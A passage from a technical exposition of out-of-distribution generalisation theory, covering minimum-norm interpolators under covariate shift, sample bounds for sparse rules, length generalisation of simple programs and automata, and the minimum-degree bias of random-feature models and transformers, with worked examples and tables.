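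When β2 = 0, the closeness condition of Theorem 4.2 excludes this problem, although the theorem's terms describe it correctly. Tr(I_T I_S†) is 1, which matches the error of 1/(2n) from noise, and the penalty term matches the error of 2λ²β1² from the penalty for small λ. Ge and colleagues even use this kind of case, with a squared norm and directions in which the source loss is flat, to explain the pseudoinverse.

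Zero is a sensible guess for b2 when nothing indicates the sign of the true coefficient. If the coefficient is β2 in one world and −β2 in another, and the source data are the same in both, any guess b2 has an average squared error of b2² + β2² over the two. This is smallest at b2 = 0, where it equals β2².

Without a penalty, the result depends on the optimiser. Gradient descent leaves b2 at its starting value because the training loss has no slope in that direction. Starting from zero gives the same b2 as ridge regression. Random starting values with variance 0.1 would add an average of 0.05 to the excess risk, even if the true coefficient is zero.

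An input that varies only slightly in the source is almost as bad as one that never varies. Suppose x2 has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the source, still has variance 1 on the target, and there are 10,000 examples. Ordinary least squares can now estimate β2, but with a variance of about 1, which adds 0.5 to the expected excess risk. Ridge regression with λ = 0.01 adds only about 0.00001 if β2 is 0, but 0.495 if β2 is 1. In general, setting b2 to zero beats estimating it when |β2| is below 1/(s√n), where s is the standard deviation of x2 in the source. The degree to which an input is effectively unseen therefore depends on both its variation in the source and the sample size.

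### When the shortest vector is wrong

A penalty on the norm doesn't always set a wrong feature's weight to zero. It does in the circle example and in linear regression with x2 = 0, because the unseen direction is orthogonal to β*. When the unseen direction isn't orthogonal to β*, the simplest solution differs from the truth.

For example, suppose the true output is x1, and two other features always equal x1 in the source. As in the cat and dog example, the model with the smallest squared norm gives each feature an equal weight, here ⅓. If the two extra features equal −x1 on the target, the model outputs x1/3 − 2x1/3 = −x1/3, so a classifier that uses the sign of the output is always wrong.

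*Domain Generalization via Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2023) shows theoretically that, on a particular data distribution, training with weight decay can do worse than random guessing out of domain, even with infinite in-domain data. The paper proposes instead penalising the nuclear norm of the network's feature matrix, which is the sum of its singular values. The nuclear norm is a convex stand-in for rank, so the penalty favours features that vary in only a few independent directions.

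### More parameters than examples

Large models have flat directions even when the source inputs vary in every direction. With more parameters than training examples, infinitely many linear models fit the sample exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest squared norm, and ridge regression approaches it as λ goes to zero. Because this interpolator also fits the noise, we need to know how much the noise increases its error on the target.

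Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples with noise of variance 1. One strong feature is +1 or −1 and has a true coefficient of 1. Another 100,000 independent weak features have true coefficients of 0. In the source, each weak feature has mean 0 and variance 0.0001. On the target, each one's variance rises to 0.01.

The squares of the weak features add up to about 10 in each example, so the smallest weights on these features that fit a residual r in one example have a squared norm of about r²/10. The average squared residual is about 1, and the weak inputs of different examples are nearly at right angles, so fitting all 1,000 residuals gives a squared norm of about 100. The expected squared error from these weights is 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 on new source inputs and 0.01 × 100 = 1 on the target. Halving these figures to match the loss, then adding the error in the strong coefficient, gives the first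 row below. The other rows come from similar approximations.

| Method | Excess risk on source | Excess risk on target |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator, 100,000 weak features | 0.0055 | 0.50 |
| Minimum-norm interpolator, 1,000,000 weak features | 0.0051 | 0.055 |
| Ridge regression with λ = 0.05, 100,000 weak features | 0.0054 | 0.0095 |
| Least squares on the strong feature alone | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

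Held-out source data would hardly distinguish the first three models, but their target errors differ by a factor of more than 50. Extra weak features help the interpolator because it spreads the noise over more weights, which reduces their total squared norm. Ridge regression helps by not fitting most of the noise, but it also shrinks the strong coefficient to about 0.90.

Several papers study these effects much more generally. In *Minimum-norm interpolation under covariate shift*, Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) prove bounds on the excess risk of such interpolators and classify shifts as beneficial or malignant, depending partly on how far the number of parameters exceeds the number of examples. They also found both kinds of shift in experiments with real image data. The shift in the example above is malignant. If the variance of the weak features had decreased from source to target,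 the fitted noise would have done less harm on the target than on the source.

Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study random-feature models, which train only the last layer of a network. They describe shifts under which the excess loss goes to zero on the source but stays at a constant level on the target. Averaging several models reduces the target loss, and so does making the model larger, as in the second row of the table.

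Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* that ridge regression can generalise to the target if the target's covariance meets certain structural conditions. When the model has few parameters, their result reduces to the bound that Ge, Tang and colleagues proved for maximum likelihood. For a wider class of targets, they show that ridge regression achieves only a rate of 1/√n, while principal component regression achieves 1/n. Principal component regression keeps only the directions in which the source inputs vary most and sets the coefficients in all other directions to zero, much like the last row of the table. It would fail if the true model had large coefficients in the directions it discards.

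## Guarantees for models that use few features

In the previous example, the shift in the weak features did not harm least squares on the strong feature alone, because that model ignores the weak features. Aaronson and colleagues generalise this observation in a theorem that covers rules that give yes/no answers and use at most k of the n input features.

### The theorem and its proof

Let f be the true rule and h a rule that the learner has found. Both are k-sparse, and f gives the correct label for every training example. For any fixed choice of k features, the rules available to the learner have VC dimension at most d. Let A be the set of all features that f or h uses, so A has at most 2k members. The theorem requires

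m ≥ C · (d + k·log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

training examples, where C is an unspecified constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse h that fits all m examples then has error at most ε on every target distribution that matches the source on A. Matching means that each combination of values of the features in A is as common in the target as in the source. All other features may change in any way.

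The first half of the proof concerns only the source. There are at most n^k ways to choose which features a rule uses, and each choice gives a class of VC dimension at most d. To shatter D points, the union of M such classes must produce all 2^D labellings, so at least one class must produce 2^D/M or more. A class of VC dimension d can't produce that many once D is large compared with d and ln M. Aaronson and colleagues show that the union has VC dimension at most 4d + 10·ln M, which here is at most 4d + 10k·ln n. The Blumer bound then implies that every k-sparse rule that fits the sample has source error at most ε.

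The second half extends this to the target. Whether h and f disagree about an input depends only on its features in A. Those features have the same joint distribution in source and target, so h has the same error on both. One training sample is therefore enough for all matching targets at once.

### Why the match must cover both rules

Aaronson and colleagues restate the grue puzzle in these terms. Each stone has two features: the time t at which someone examines it, and e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. A rule must output 1 for green and 0 for blue. The true rule is f = e, and every training example has t before some date T. The grue rule outputs e before T and 1 − e afterwards.

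Suppose the target contains the same mix of stones, all examined after T. Source and target match on e, the only feature that f uses, but the grue rule is wrong about every stone. The theorem covers the rule "e" but not the grue rule, because the grue rule also uses t and the distribution of t has changed completely. If k = 1, the grue rule isn't a candidate.

It isn't enough for source and target to match on h's features alone, either. Suppose emeralds turn blue at T, so that the grue rule is true. A learner that prefers few features would return "e". Source and target match perfectly on every feature this learner uses, but it is wrong about every stone after T.

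Unlike the discrepancy bound of Ben-David and colleagues, the sparse theorem can distinguish the correct rule for the red-pixel photos from the XOR rule, because its condition depends on which features h uses.

### Checking the condition

Unlabelled target data is enough to check the half of the condition that concerns h. A rule that uses three yes/no features, for example, divides the inputs into eight groups, whose sizes are easy to compare between source and target.

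Comparing the source and target one feature at a time could miss a shift. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 are fair coin flips, but x2 and x3 are always equal in the source and independent in the target. Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both. If the true label is x1, the rule "x1 XOR x2 XOR x3" is always right in the source but wrong half the time in the target.

The other half of the condition concerns the features that f uses, which are unknown. A user could combine h's three features with every set of three others and compare the distributions of each combination. With 711 features, this would take about 59 million comparisons. If the distributions matched in all of them, the condition would hold for any 3-sparse f. But a shift in a single irrelevant feature would produce a mismatch in 249,571 of them, and the theorem is meant to allow such shifts. In practice, someone has to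 argue from knowledge of the subject that the relevant features haven't shifted. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment on census data, which compared single features between two states, doesn't verify the condition.

### How many samples for 711 features

The formula above is unsuitable for calculating a sample size because it contains the constant C. For yes/no features, one can instead count the rules directly and use the finite version of the Blumer bound, m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε. The census data have 711 columns, which is a realistic value for n. Suppose all the columns are yes/no features and the truth is a function of three of them.

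There are 711·710·709/6 = 59,651,715 ways to choose three features. Three yes/no features have 8 combinations of values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions of each triple. This gives about 15.3 billion rules, and the logarithm of that number is 23.45. For an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the bound is (23.45 + 3.00)/0.01, or about 2,645 samples. (It counts some rules more than once, since a function of two features belongs to many triples, but this only makes the bound slightly too large.)

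| Features used (k) | Ways to choose them | Functions of each choice | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 711 | 4 | 1,095 |
| 2 | 252,405 | 16 | 1,821 |
| 3 | 59,651,715 | 256 | 2,645 |
| 5 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 5,321 |
| 10 | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 76,328 |

Searching among more features requires few extra samples. Doubling n to 1,422 adds only 208 when k = 3. At k = 10, most of the samples are needed because the learner allows every function of the ten features, which corresponds to the d in the theorem. A learner that considered only simple functions of ten features, such as "at least four of these are true", would need far fewer samples.

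### Partial overlap

An exact match is rare, so Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for distributions that merely overlap on A. The latest version of their paper measures the overlap by the weight ratio r, which is defined using the events that depend only on the features in A and have a target probability of at least ε. Each event has a quotient, its source probability divided by its target probability, and r is the smallest of these quotients (strictly, their greatest lower bound). It is at most 1, and equals 1 if the distributions match.

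Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner used this ratio in *Domain adaptation* (2012), which examines whether a larger sample from the wrong distribution can replace a sample from the right one. Here it can, as long as r is above zero. If h is wrong on a fraction ε of target inputs, it must be wrong on at least a fraction rε of source inputs. Each training example therefore has a chance of at least rε of exposing h, and the required number of samples becomes

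m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (rε).

Suppose a feature in A is present in 1% of source inputs and 10% of target inputs. The event "the feature is present" then has a quotient of 0.1. If no other event has a lower quotient, r = 0.1 and the sample count rises from 2,645 to 26,445.

The ratio can depend strongly on the direction of the shift. In one example from Aaronson and colleagues, a single feature is uniform between 0 and K in the source and exponential with mean 1 in the target. With K = 10 and ε = 0.01, r is about 0.1. The source never produces values above 10. The target does with probability 0.000045, which is too small to count. With K = 3, about 5% of target values lie outside the source's range, so r is zero and there is no guarantee.

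If we swap the two distributions and set K to 10 again, r falls to about 0.0005. The exponential source almost never produces values between 9.9 and 10, which make up 1% of the uniform target. The learner would need about 2,100 times as many samples as with a perfect match.

### Rules that depend on a few directions

When the choice of coordinates is arbitrary, a sparse rule can be replaced by a subspace junta g(Wx), which uses k weighted sums of the inputs rather than k features. If the true rule is g*(W*x), let A be the space spanned by the rows of W and W*. Almost the same theorem then holds, provided that the projection of the inputs onto A has the same distribution in source and target, or a weight ratio of at least r. The inputs may change in any way in directions orthogonal to A.

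The number of samples now depends on the VC dimension of the whole class of juntas, which can be infinite even when k = 1 and g is fixed. Aaronson and colleagues show this with a square wave. Let g(z) be 1 if z rounded down is odd and 0 if it is even, and let the rules be g(w·x) for all vectors w of length 1. Take the points (2, 0), (4, 0) and (8, 0), and suppose we want to give them the labels 1, 0 and 1. Write the labels after a binary point, 0.101, which is 0.625 in decimal, and use that as the first coordinate of w. The weighted sums are then

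- 2 × 0.625 = 1.25, which rounds down to 1 and gives the label 1
- 4 × 0.625 = 2.5, which rounds down to 2 and gives the label 0
- 8 × 0.625 = 5, which is odd and gives the label 1.

Each doubling moves the next binary digit just left of the binary point, where it decides whether the integer part is odd. The same construction fits any labels on any number of points, so no number of samples is enough. A learner that considered every one-dimensional junta would have this problem even though each junta uses only one direction.

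The remedy is to restrict g. In a semi-algebraic class, a rule evaluates t polynomials of degree at most ℓ on the k weighted sums, notes which of them are positive and combines the results by a fixed logical formula. Neural networks of a given size with ReLU activations are of this type. Aaronson and colleagues bound the VC dimension of such a class of juntas by

2·(kn + t·(k+ℓ choose ℓ))·log₂(12t(ℓ+1)).

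The expression kn + t·(k+ℓ choose ℓ) is the number of adjustable parameters, namely the entries of W and the polynomial coefficients. For fixed k, ℓ and t, the bound grows in proportion to n. No bound for these classes could grow more slowly, because they include all single linear thresholds, which have VC dimension n + 1.

Here are the upper bounds for one quadratic threshold (t = 1, ℓ = 2) with 711 inputs:

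| What the quadratic may depend on | VC dimension at most |
|---|---|
| Any three of the features | 241 |
| Any three weighted sums of the features | 22,158 |
| All 711 features | 253,829 |

These are only upper bounds, so their ratios are rough, but they suggest that learning takes many more samples if we don't assume that the model depends on only a few of the given coordinates. The number of samples needed to find the right features grows with log n, while the number needed to find the right directions grows with n.

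The overlap condition also becomes harder to meet. Suppose the truth is the sign of x1, which is always +1 or −1, and the learner returns the sign of x1 + 0.001·x2. If x2 is standard normal in the source, the two rules practically never disagree there, but their directions differ slightly, so A is the whole plane and the distribution of x2 has to match too. If the standard deviation of x2 rises to 10,000 in the target, the learned rule is wrong about 46% of the time. Feature selection can avoid this problem by leaving x2 out altogether, but a direction estimated from data will usually be slightly off.

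### Noisy labels

So far, f has been right about every training example. The first version of the paper left noisy labels as an open problem, and the latest one adds two theorems about them, one for sparse rules and one for subspace juntas. The learner now returns the rule with the fewest training errors, and with high probability its target error is at most

(opt + λ)/r + ε.

Here opt is the lowest source error of any rule in the class, and λ is the joint error, the smallest total of source and target error for any single rule. The rule that achieves this minimum replaces f in the definition of A. This λ appeared as c in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues and is unrelated to the weight on a simplicity penalty.

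The proof compares the learned rule with this best joint rule. With enough samples, the learned rule has source error at most opt + rε. The two rules can disagree on an input only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on the source is at most opt + rε plus the joint rule's source error. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most 1/r times the source rate. The learned rule's target error is at most this target disagreement rate plus the joint rule's target error, and that sum is no greater than the bound.

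Suppose 1% of labels are wrong in both source and target, and the true rule is the best available. Then opt is 0.01 and λ is 0.02. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.04 if the distributions match and 0.31 if r = 0.1. The bound of 0.31 is far too high if the labelling mistakes are random. In that case, a rule that disagrees with the truth on a fraction q of inputs has error 0.01 + 0.98q. If its source error is within 0.001 of the best, q is at most 0.00102 on the source and 0.0102 on the target, so its target error is at most 0.02. The general bound is weaker because it also covers systematic mistakes, which may be concentrated on inputs that are ten times as common in the target.

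Noise also raises the number of samples needed, which grows as 1/(rε)² rather than 1/(rε). For 3-sparse rules on 711 yes/no features, applying Hoeffding's inequality to every rule at once gives about 543,000 samples when r = 1 and 54 million when r = 0.1.

The bound also helps explain why these theorems don't conflict with Ben-David and Urner's hardness result, in which the number of samples needed can grow without limit. Ben-David and Urner assume that some rule in a small class is perfect on the target, but not that it is accurate on the source. Both opt and λ can therefore be large, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. They also describe settings in which most of the data are unlabelled target examples, and the number of labelled source examples needed is again the usual one set by the VC dimension. Aaronson and colleagues, however, use no target data in training.

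### Overlap in place of a simplicity gap

The theorems of Ge and colleagues and those for sparse rules rest on quite different assumptions:

| | Penalised maximum likelihood | Sparse rules |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Probabilities from a correct parametric model | Yes/no labels, with no likelihood model |
| Simplicity of the truth | Lowest R of all source-compatible models, by a margin Δ | At most k features |
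| Shape of the loss | Smooth, and curved at every source-compatible model | No condition |
| Overlap of source and target inputs | None needed | Needed on the features that f and h use |
| What the learner must return | The exact minimiser of loss plus penalty | Any k-sparse rule that fits |

In the one-parameter example, the source and target inputs never coincide, so the weight ratio for x is zero. The sparse theorem would give no guarantee for such a problem, although maximum likelihood can solve it.

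The sparse theorem doesn't require the truth to be the simplest rule that fits the source. The truth may use three features while another rule fits with one, and the guarantee holds for both if the overlap condition does. This condition rules out the ties that the other approach uses simplicity to break. If h agrees with f on every source input and the weight ratio on A is positive for every ε, then h also agrees with f on the target, apart from events of probability zero. Any rule that fits the source but fails on the target therefore violates the condition. So when k = 2, the theorem gives a learner no basis for choosing "green" over "grue".

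Sparsity helps in a less direct way. A rule that uses fewer features needs overlap on fewer features, so its guarantee extends to more target distributions. A learner can therefore try rules with one feature, then two, and so on, stopping at the first that fits. This search doesn't require knowing k, because f itself fits, so the search stops at k features or fewer. The learner needs to know k only to judge whether the sample is large enough.

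Even then, h may differ from f. If two columns of a table are always equal in both the source and the target, rules that use either column are equally accurate, and the theorem holds for both rules. The guarantee concerns predictions, so it does not show that the selected features cause the outcome.

The theorem doesn't provide a way to find a sparse rule either. Trying all 60 million triples of features on 2,645 examples takes at most about 158 billion checks, which is feasible on an ordinary computer, but there are 8.5 × 10²¹ sets of ten features, too many to try. Aaronson and colleagues list explicit algorithms for finding the relevant subspace as an open problem.

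## Recovering an exact rule: programs and polynomials

An error rate of 1% is too high for some tasks. A program that adds numbers, for example, should be right for numbers of any length. Length generalisation means learning from short inputs and then answering correctly on longer ones. The source never produces the long inputs, so the overlap condition for sparse rules can fail completely. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Thomas Chen, Tengyu Ma and Zhiyuan Li show that a learner that prefers simple programs can still recover some kinds of rule exactly, and they calculate how long the training inputs have to be.

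### The simplest program that fits every short string

The inputs are strings of 0s and 1s, and a rule labels each string 0 or 1. Chen, Ma and Li fix a programming language in which every program finishes, and a complexity measure, such as program length, under which only finitely many programs have complexity c or less, for any c. The training set contains every string of up to N bits with its correct label, rather than a random sample. This makes 2^(N+1) − 1 strings, counting the empty one. The minimum-complexity interpolator returns the least complex program that labels all of them correctly.

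E. M. Gold proved in 1967 that a learner of this kind finds the true rule once N is large enough, but he didn't show how large N must be. Let N(c) be the smallest length such that any two different rules of complexity at most c disagree on some string of that length or shorter. Chen, Ma and Li prove that the minimum-complexity interpolator identifies every rule of complexity at most c once N reaches N(c), and that no learner can do so with a smaller N.

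If N is smaller than N(c), then two different rules of complexity at most c agree on every training string. Any learner receives the same data whichever rule is true, so it returns the same answer and is wrong in at least one case.

The true rule fits the data, so the interpolator returns a rule that is no more complex than the true one. Both rules therefore have complexity at most c. If N is at least N(c), they also agree on every string of up to N(c) bits, so they are the same rule.

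Ge and colleagues had to assume a simplicity gap, but here the gap follows from the data. Once N reaches N(c), every wrong rule that fits the data has complexity above c and is therefore more complex than the true rule. However, the theorem holds for any complexity measure, so it gives no reason to prefer one measure over another.

### A two-state automaton

A finite automaton reads a string one bit at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Its label for the string depends only on the final state. Chen, Ma and Li measure complexity by the number of states and show that strings of up to 2c − 2 bits are enough to recover the rule of an automaton with c states.

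For two states, that means two bits. Suppose the true rule gives the label 1 to strings with an even number of 1s. The empty string and "0" then have label 1, and "1" has label 0. This rules out one-state automata, which give every string the same label. A two-state automaton that fits must start in a state A with label 1, stay there on a 0 and move to a state B with label 0 on a 1. These three strings don't show where the automaton goes from B, so four automata still fit:

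| Strings that get label 1 | Label of "10" | Label of "11" |
|---|---|---|
| Even number of 1s | 0 | 1 |
| No 1s | 0 | 0 |
| Last bit is not 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even number of 1s after the last 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each automaton gives a different pair of labels to "10" and "11", so the labels of these two strings identify the true automaton. The labels of the seven strings of up to two bits therefore determine the label of every longer string. A learner that saw only strings of up to one bit would have to choose among four equally simple rules, and each of the three wrong ones mislabels about half of all long strings.

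The general proof separates states by adding suffixes. With no suffix, the labels divide the states of the smallest automaton for the rule into two groups. As long as there are fewer than c groups, allowing suffixes one bit longer splits at least one of them, so suffixes of up to c − 2 bits separate all c states. Every state can be reached with at most c − 1 bits, and one more bit follows each transition out of it. Adding the suffix gives a total length of at most c + (c − 2) = 2c − 2 bits.

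For ten states, the length is 18 bits and the training set has 524,287 strings. For 20 states, these rise to 38 bits and about 550 billion strings. If 1% error on strings from the training distribution were acceptable, only about 5,600 random examples would be enough for ten states, with 95% confidence, according to the classical bound of Blumer and colleagues.

The guarantee assumes that the training set contains every short string. A ten-state automaton can assign label 1 to a single eight-bit string and label 0 to every other string. If the training set omits that eight-bit string, the simplest automaton that fits the data has one state and labels every string 0.

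Gaps in the data also make the search harder. Finding the smallest automaton that fits an arbitrary set of labelled strings is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The suffix method avoids this difficulty because it has every string it needs. For programs in general, Chen, Ma and Li acknowledge that the interpolator's search is intractable. They study the interpolator to learn what the data determine without analysing gradient descent.

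### When nobody can compute the required length

A useful guarantee needs a formula or algorithm that gives an upper bound on N(c). Chen, Ma and Li prove that such a formula or algorithm exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two programs compute the same rule.

Suppose F(c) is a computable upper bound on N(c). We can then compare two programs of complexity at most c by running both on every string of up to F(c) bits. If they agree on all of these strings, they agree everywhere. Conversely, if an algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent, we can go through all pairs of complexity at most c, discard the equivalent ones, and search for the shortest string on which the two programs in each remaining pair disagree. Every search ends, and the longest string found has length N(c).

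This rules out a computable bound for context-free grammars, which build strings by repeatedly replacing symbols. For example, the replacements S → 0S1 and S → (nothing) produce the empty string, 01, 0011, 000111 and so on. No algorithm can decide whether two context-free grammars produce the same strings, even when each replacement introduces at most one symbol that can be replaced again. N(c) is finite for every c, but for any computable function f, such as f(c) = 2^(2^c), N(c) exceeds f(c) for infinitely many values of c.

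A computable bound also lets a learner decide when to stop. Given F and an upper limit c on the complexity of the true rule, the learner can wait until N reaches F(c) and then return an answer that is certain to be right. Without c, it can never be certain, because if every string so far has label 0, the true rule may be "always 0" or may give label 1 to a single longer string.

### Programs that resemble transformers

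The main results of Chen, Ma and Li concern C-RASP, the language of counting operations. It can express everything that transformers with finite precision can compute, and transformers with infinite precision can compute everything it expresses. The one-layer programs they study give a string of n bits the label 1 if

a·(number of 1s) − b·n − d > 0,

where a, b and d are whole numbers of size at most T, and a is positive. T is the precision of the program and serves as its complexity. Training strings with a length of order T² are enough.

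For example, suppose the true rule is "more than 9/10 of the bits are 1s", which has a = 10, b = 9 and d = 0. The rule "more than 8/9 of the bits are 1s" is simpler, with a = 9 and b = 8. Among strings of up to nine bits, both rules accept only those made entirely of 1s. They first disagree on ten-bit strings with nine 1s. A learner that sees every string of up to nine bits therefore returns the 8/9 rule, and mislabels a string of 1,000 bits if 895 of them are 1s.

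Two-layer programs have K heads. After every bit, each head checks whether the share of 1s so far exceeds a threshold, and the second layer compares a weighted count of these results with another threshold. Under some restrictions on the parameters, strings of length T^O(K) suffice, which means T to a power at most proportional to K. If that power were exactly K, strings of up to 1,000 bits would suffice for three heads with T = 10, and there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ such strings. Chen, Ma and Li have no matching lower bound, but they guess that a length of order T^K is necessary when K is small compared with T.

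Their proof draws each string as a path that moves one step right for every bit and one step up for every 1. Each head measures the fraction of time the path spends above a straight line through the origin. If two programs differ, some smooth path separates them. The possible segment lengths of such a path form a region with flat sides. Because the equations of those sides have small whole-number coefficients, the region can't be arbitrarily thin, so it contains a path that still separates the programs after small changes. Rounding that path to a grid gives a string whose length depends on how thin the region is.

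The bounds for more layers remained open until 2026. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that no computable bound exists for C-RASP in general. It gives a tight exponential bound for a fragment called C-RASP₊, which can express the same rules as transformers with fixed precision. The known results are:

| Kind of rule | Complexity | Length of training strings that suffices |
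|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | c states | 2c − 2 |
| Context-free grammars | total size c | no computable bound |
| One-layer C-RASP, in the form above | precision T | order T² |
| Two-layer C-RASP, restricted | precision T, K heads | T^O(K) |
| C-RASP in general | program size | no computable bound |
| C-RASP₊ | program size | exponential |

Even when the length limit is exponential, a learner needs only enough strings to tell the true rule from the other candidates. Using every string up to a million bits would take more than 2^1,000,000 examples. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) shows that highly repetitive strings can separate the candidates. It writes these strings as "power words", which record each repeated block and its number of repetitions. For example, half a million 0s followed by half a million 1s takes only two symbols and two 19-digit binary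 numbers. In this compressed form, strings of polynomial length suffice. The number of examples required is then exponential in the size of the smallest program for the rule, and this bound is tight.

That is much better than listing every string, but an exponential number of examples is practical only for small programs. The examples must also include the right repetitive strings, which a random sample of text might never contain.

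### The polynomial of lowest degree

Polynomials give a different measure of simplicity, and gradient descent sometimes favours functions that are simple by this measure without any explicit penalty. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues study functions whose input variables are each +1 or −1. The learner sees the correct output for every input in one part of the domain and for no input in the rest.

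The minimum-degree interpolator is the function with the lowest degree profile among those that fit all the seen inputs. A degree profile lists the sum of a function's squared coefficients at each degree, and profiles are compared from the highest degree down. Exactly one such function always exists. If two different functions tied, their average would also fit and would have a lower profile, because the average of two different vectors of equal length is shorter than either.

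For example, let the true function be x1·x2 + x1·x3·x4, and suppose x1 is +1 in every training example. Replacing x1 by 1 gives the minimum-degree interpolator, x2 + x3·x4. When x1 is −1, the true function equals −(x2 + x3·x4), so the learned function has the right size but the wrong sign. Its mean squared error there is 8, whereas a model that always output 0 would have an error of 2.

The unseen part of the domain can also be a combination of inputs. Abbe and colleagues consider the majority vote of three people, where the training data never show voters 1 and 2 both voting −1. The majority is

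(x1 + x2 + x3 − x1·x2·x3)/2.

On the training data, at least one of x1 and x2 is +1, so (1 − x1)(1 − x2) is always zero. Adding x3/2 times this expression doesn't affect the fit, and it removes the term of degree 3:

(x1 + x2 + 2·x3 − x1·x3 − x2·x3)/2.

If voters 1 and 2 both vote −1 and voter 3 votes +1, the new formula gives +1, but the majority is −1.

### Why random features favour low degree

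Abbe and colleagues prove that random-feature models learn the minimum-degree interpolator in the limit where first the number of features and then the number of inputs, d, go to infinity. Such a model applies an activation function to many random weighted sums of its inputs and trains only the weights on the results. The result holds when the true function depends on a fixed number of inputs and the activation function meets certain conditions.

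Gradient descent from zero returns the fit with the smallest squared norm. In a typical random feature, a product of k inputs has a squared coefficient of order 1/d^k. Learning a coefficient v on such a product therefore requires a squared norm of about v²·d^k, which grows with the degree k.

Suppose the true function is x1·x2 and x1 is always +1 in the training data. Models of the form w·x2 + v·x1·x2 fit the data if w + v = 1. With d inputs, their penalty is about d·w² + d²·v², ignoring constants. The penalty is smallest at v = 1/(d + 1), which is 0.0625 for 15 inputs and 0.0099 for 100. As d grows, v approaches 0 and the model approaches x2.

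The result also depends on the activation function. With squaring, a product of two inputs is exactly as simple as a single input, so the best split is w = v = ½, and the model outputs 0 whenever x1 is −1. This is the half-and-half model from the cat and dog example. ReLU still produces a bias towards low degrees, but a weaker one.

Abbe and colleagues also prove a version for diagonal and two-layer linear networks when one input never varies. The final weight on that input is close to zero if training starts from small enough weights, which for two-layer networks must also meet a further condition. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper fully connected linear networks.

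### Tests on transformers

For transformers, there are experiments but no such theorem. Abbe and colleagues trained encoder-only transformers, in which every position can attend to every other, on functions of 15 inputs. In all three main tests, the networks learned something very close to the minimum-degree interpolator. They did so even for a true function that was unchanged by shifting all the inputs along in a circle, although its minimum-degree interpolator lacked this symmetry.

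Ordinary multilayer networks did so less completely and kept part of the higher-degree terms. Larger learning rates could increase that part.

The result also depends on the direction of attention. In a causal transformer, as in most language models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The next table shows how much of a two-input product such a network kept when one input was always +1. The figures are averages over ten runs with 16 inputs, x0 to x15. The true function has a value of 1, and the minimum-degree interpolator has a value of 0.

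| True function | Constant input | Without position embeddings | With position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0·x1 | x0 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| x0·x1 | x1 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| x14·x15 | x14 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| x14·x15 | x15 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| x2·x8 | x2 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| x2·x8 | x8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Position embeddings give a transformer the position of each input. Without them, moving the constant input by one place could determine whether the network mostly dropped the product or kept about half of it.

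Irrelevant inputs can also affect which function a transformer learns. With x0 held constant and the true function x0·x1·x2·x3, an encoder-only transformer almost recovered the true function when these four were its only inputs. When a few irrelevant inputs were added, it learned x1·x2·x3 instead. Abbe and colleagues think this explains why a transformer in the earlier experiment learned "all the bits are 1" instead of following the lowest-degree rule. Every bit mattered in that task, which they regard as a boundary case.

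### One rule under two measures

The number of examples needed to recover the "even number of 1s" rule depends heavily on the measure of simplicity. A learner that minimises the number of states needs only the seven strings of up to two bits. Writing +1 for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1 turns the rule into the product of all the inputs, called parity, and a learner that minimises polynomial degree needs far more examples to recover it.

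Suppose the target is parity on 15 variables and the training set contains all 32,768 possible inputs except the one with fifteen −1s. The functions that fit are parity plus any constant multiple of (1 − x1)(1 − x2)…(1 − x15), since this product is zero on every training input. Adding the product once cancels parity's degree-15 term, which gives the minimum-degree interpolator. On the missing input the product is 2¹⁵, so the interpolator outputs 32,767 instead of −1.

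Abbe and colleagues prove a more general result for training sets that contain all inputs with at most r values of −1. For a parity of k inputs, the squared test loss of the minimum-degree interpolator exceeds the square of (k−1 choose r). With k = 15 and r = 10, this bound is 1,002,001. In their experiment with a multilayer network, lowering r led the network to learn less of the full parity term and more low-degree terms. They treat the number of −1s as a stand-in for length and offer the result as an explanation of why networks that learn parity on short inputs fail on longer ones.

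### Inputs with more than two values

The theorem for random features relies heavily on the inputs being +1 or −1. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, extend it to real-valued inputs, but only when the random weights shrink towards zero while the number of inputs stays fixed, and the activation function is a polynomial without missing terms.

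With ordinary random weights the result can fail. Suppose the true function is the constant 1, x1 is always 1 in training and each of the other inputs takes at least three values. The minimum-degree interpolator is the constant 1, which is correct everywhere. But a random-feature model with the activation (1 + z)² converges to

⅖·x1 + ⅗

as the number of features and then the number of inputs go to infinity. At x1 = −1 this outputs 0.2. A simulation with 15 inputs and 1,024 features came close to the predicted function.

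The fractions come from a norm calculation. When the inputs are ±1, each x² equals 1 and forms part of the constant. When the inputs take three or more values, x² is a separate term, and the model must cancel it for every input that varies. This gives a constant a much larger norm penalty. For large d, the penalty is about A²·d/6 for a constant A and about B²·d/4 for a term B·x1. With A + B = 1, the total penalty is smallest at A = ⅗ and B = ⅖.

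Pushkin and colleagues prove that the preference for low-degree functions reappears if the data encode each value as a complex root of unity, such as 1, i, −1 or −i. Their transformers learned minimum-degree functions on some integer tasks and higher-degree functions on others. Changing how the data represent the same values can therefore change which rule a model learns, as in the grue example.

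### Learning from inputs that never varied

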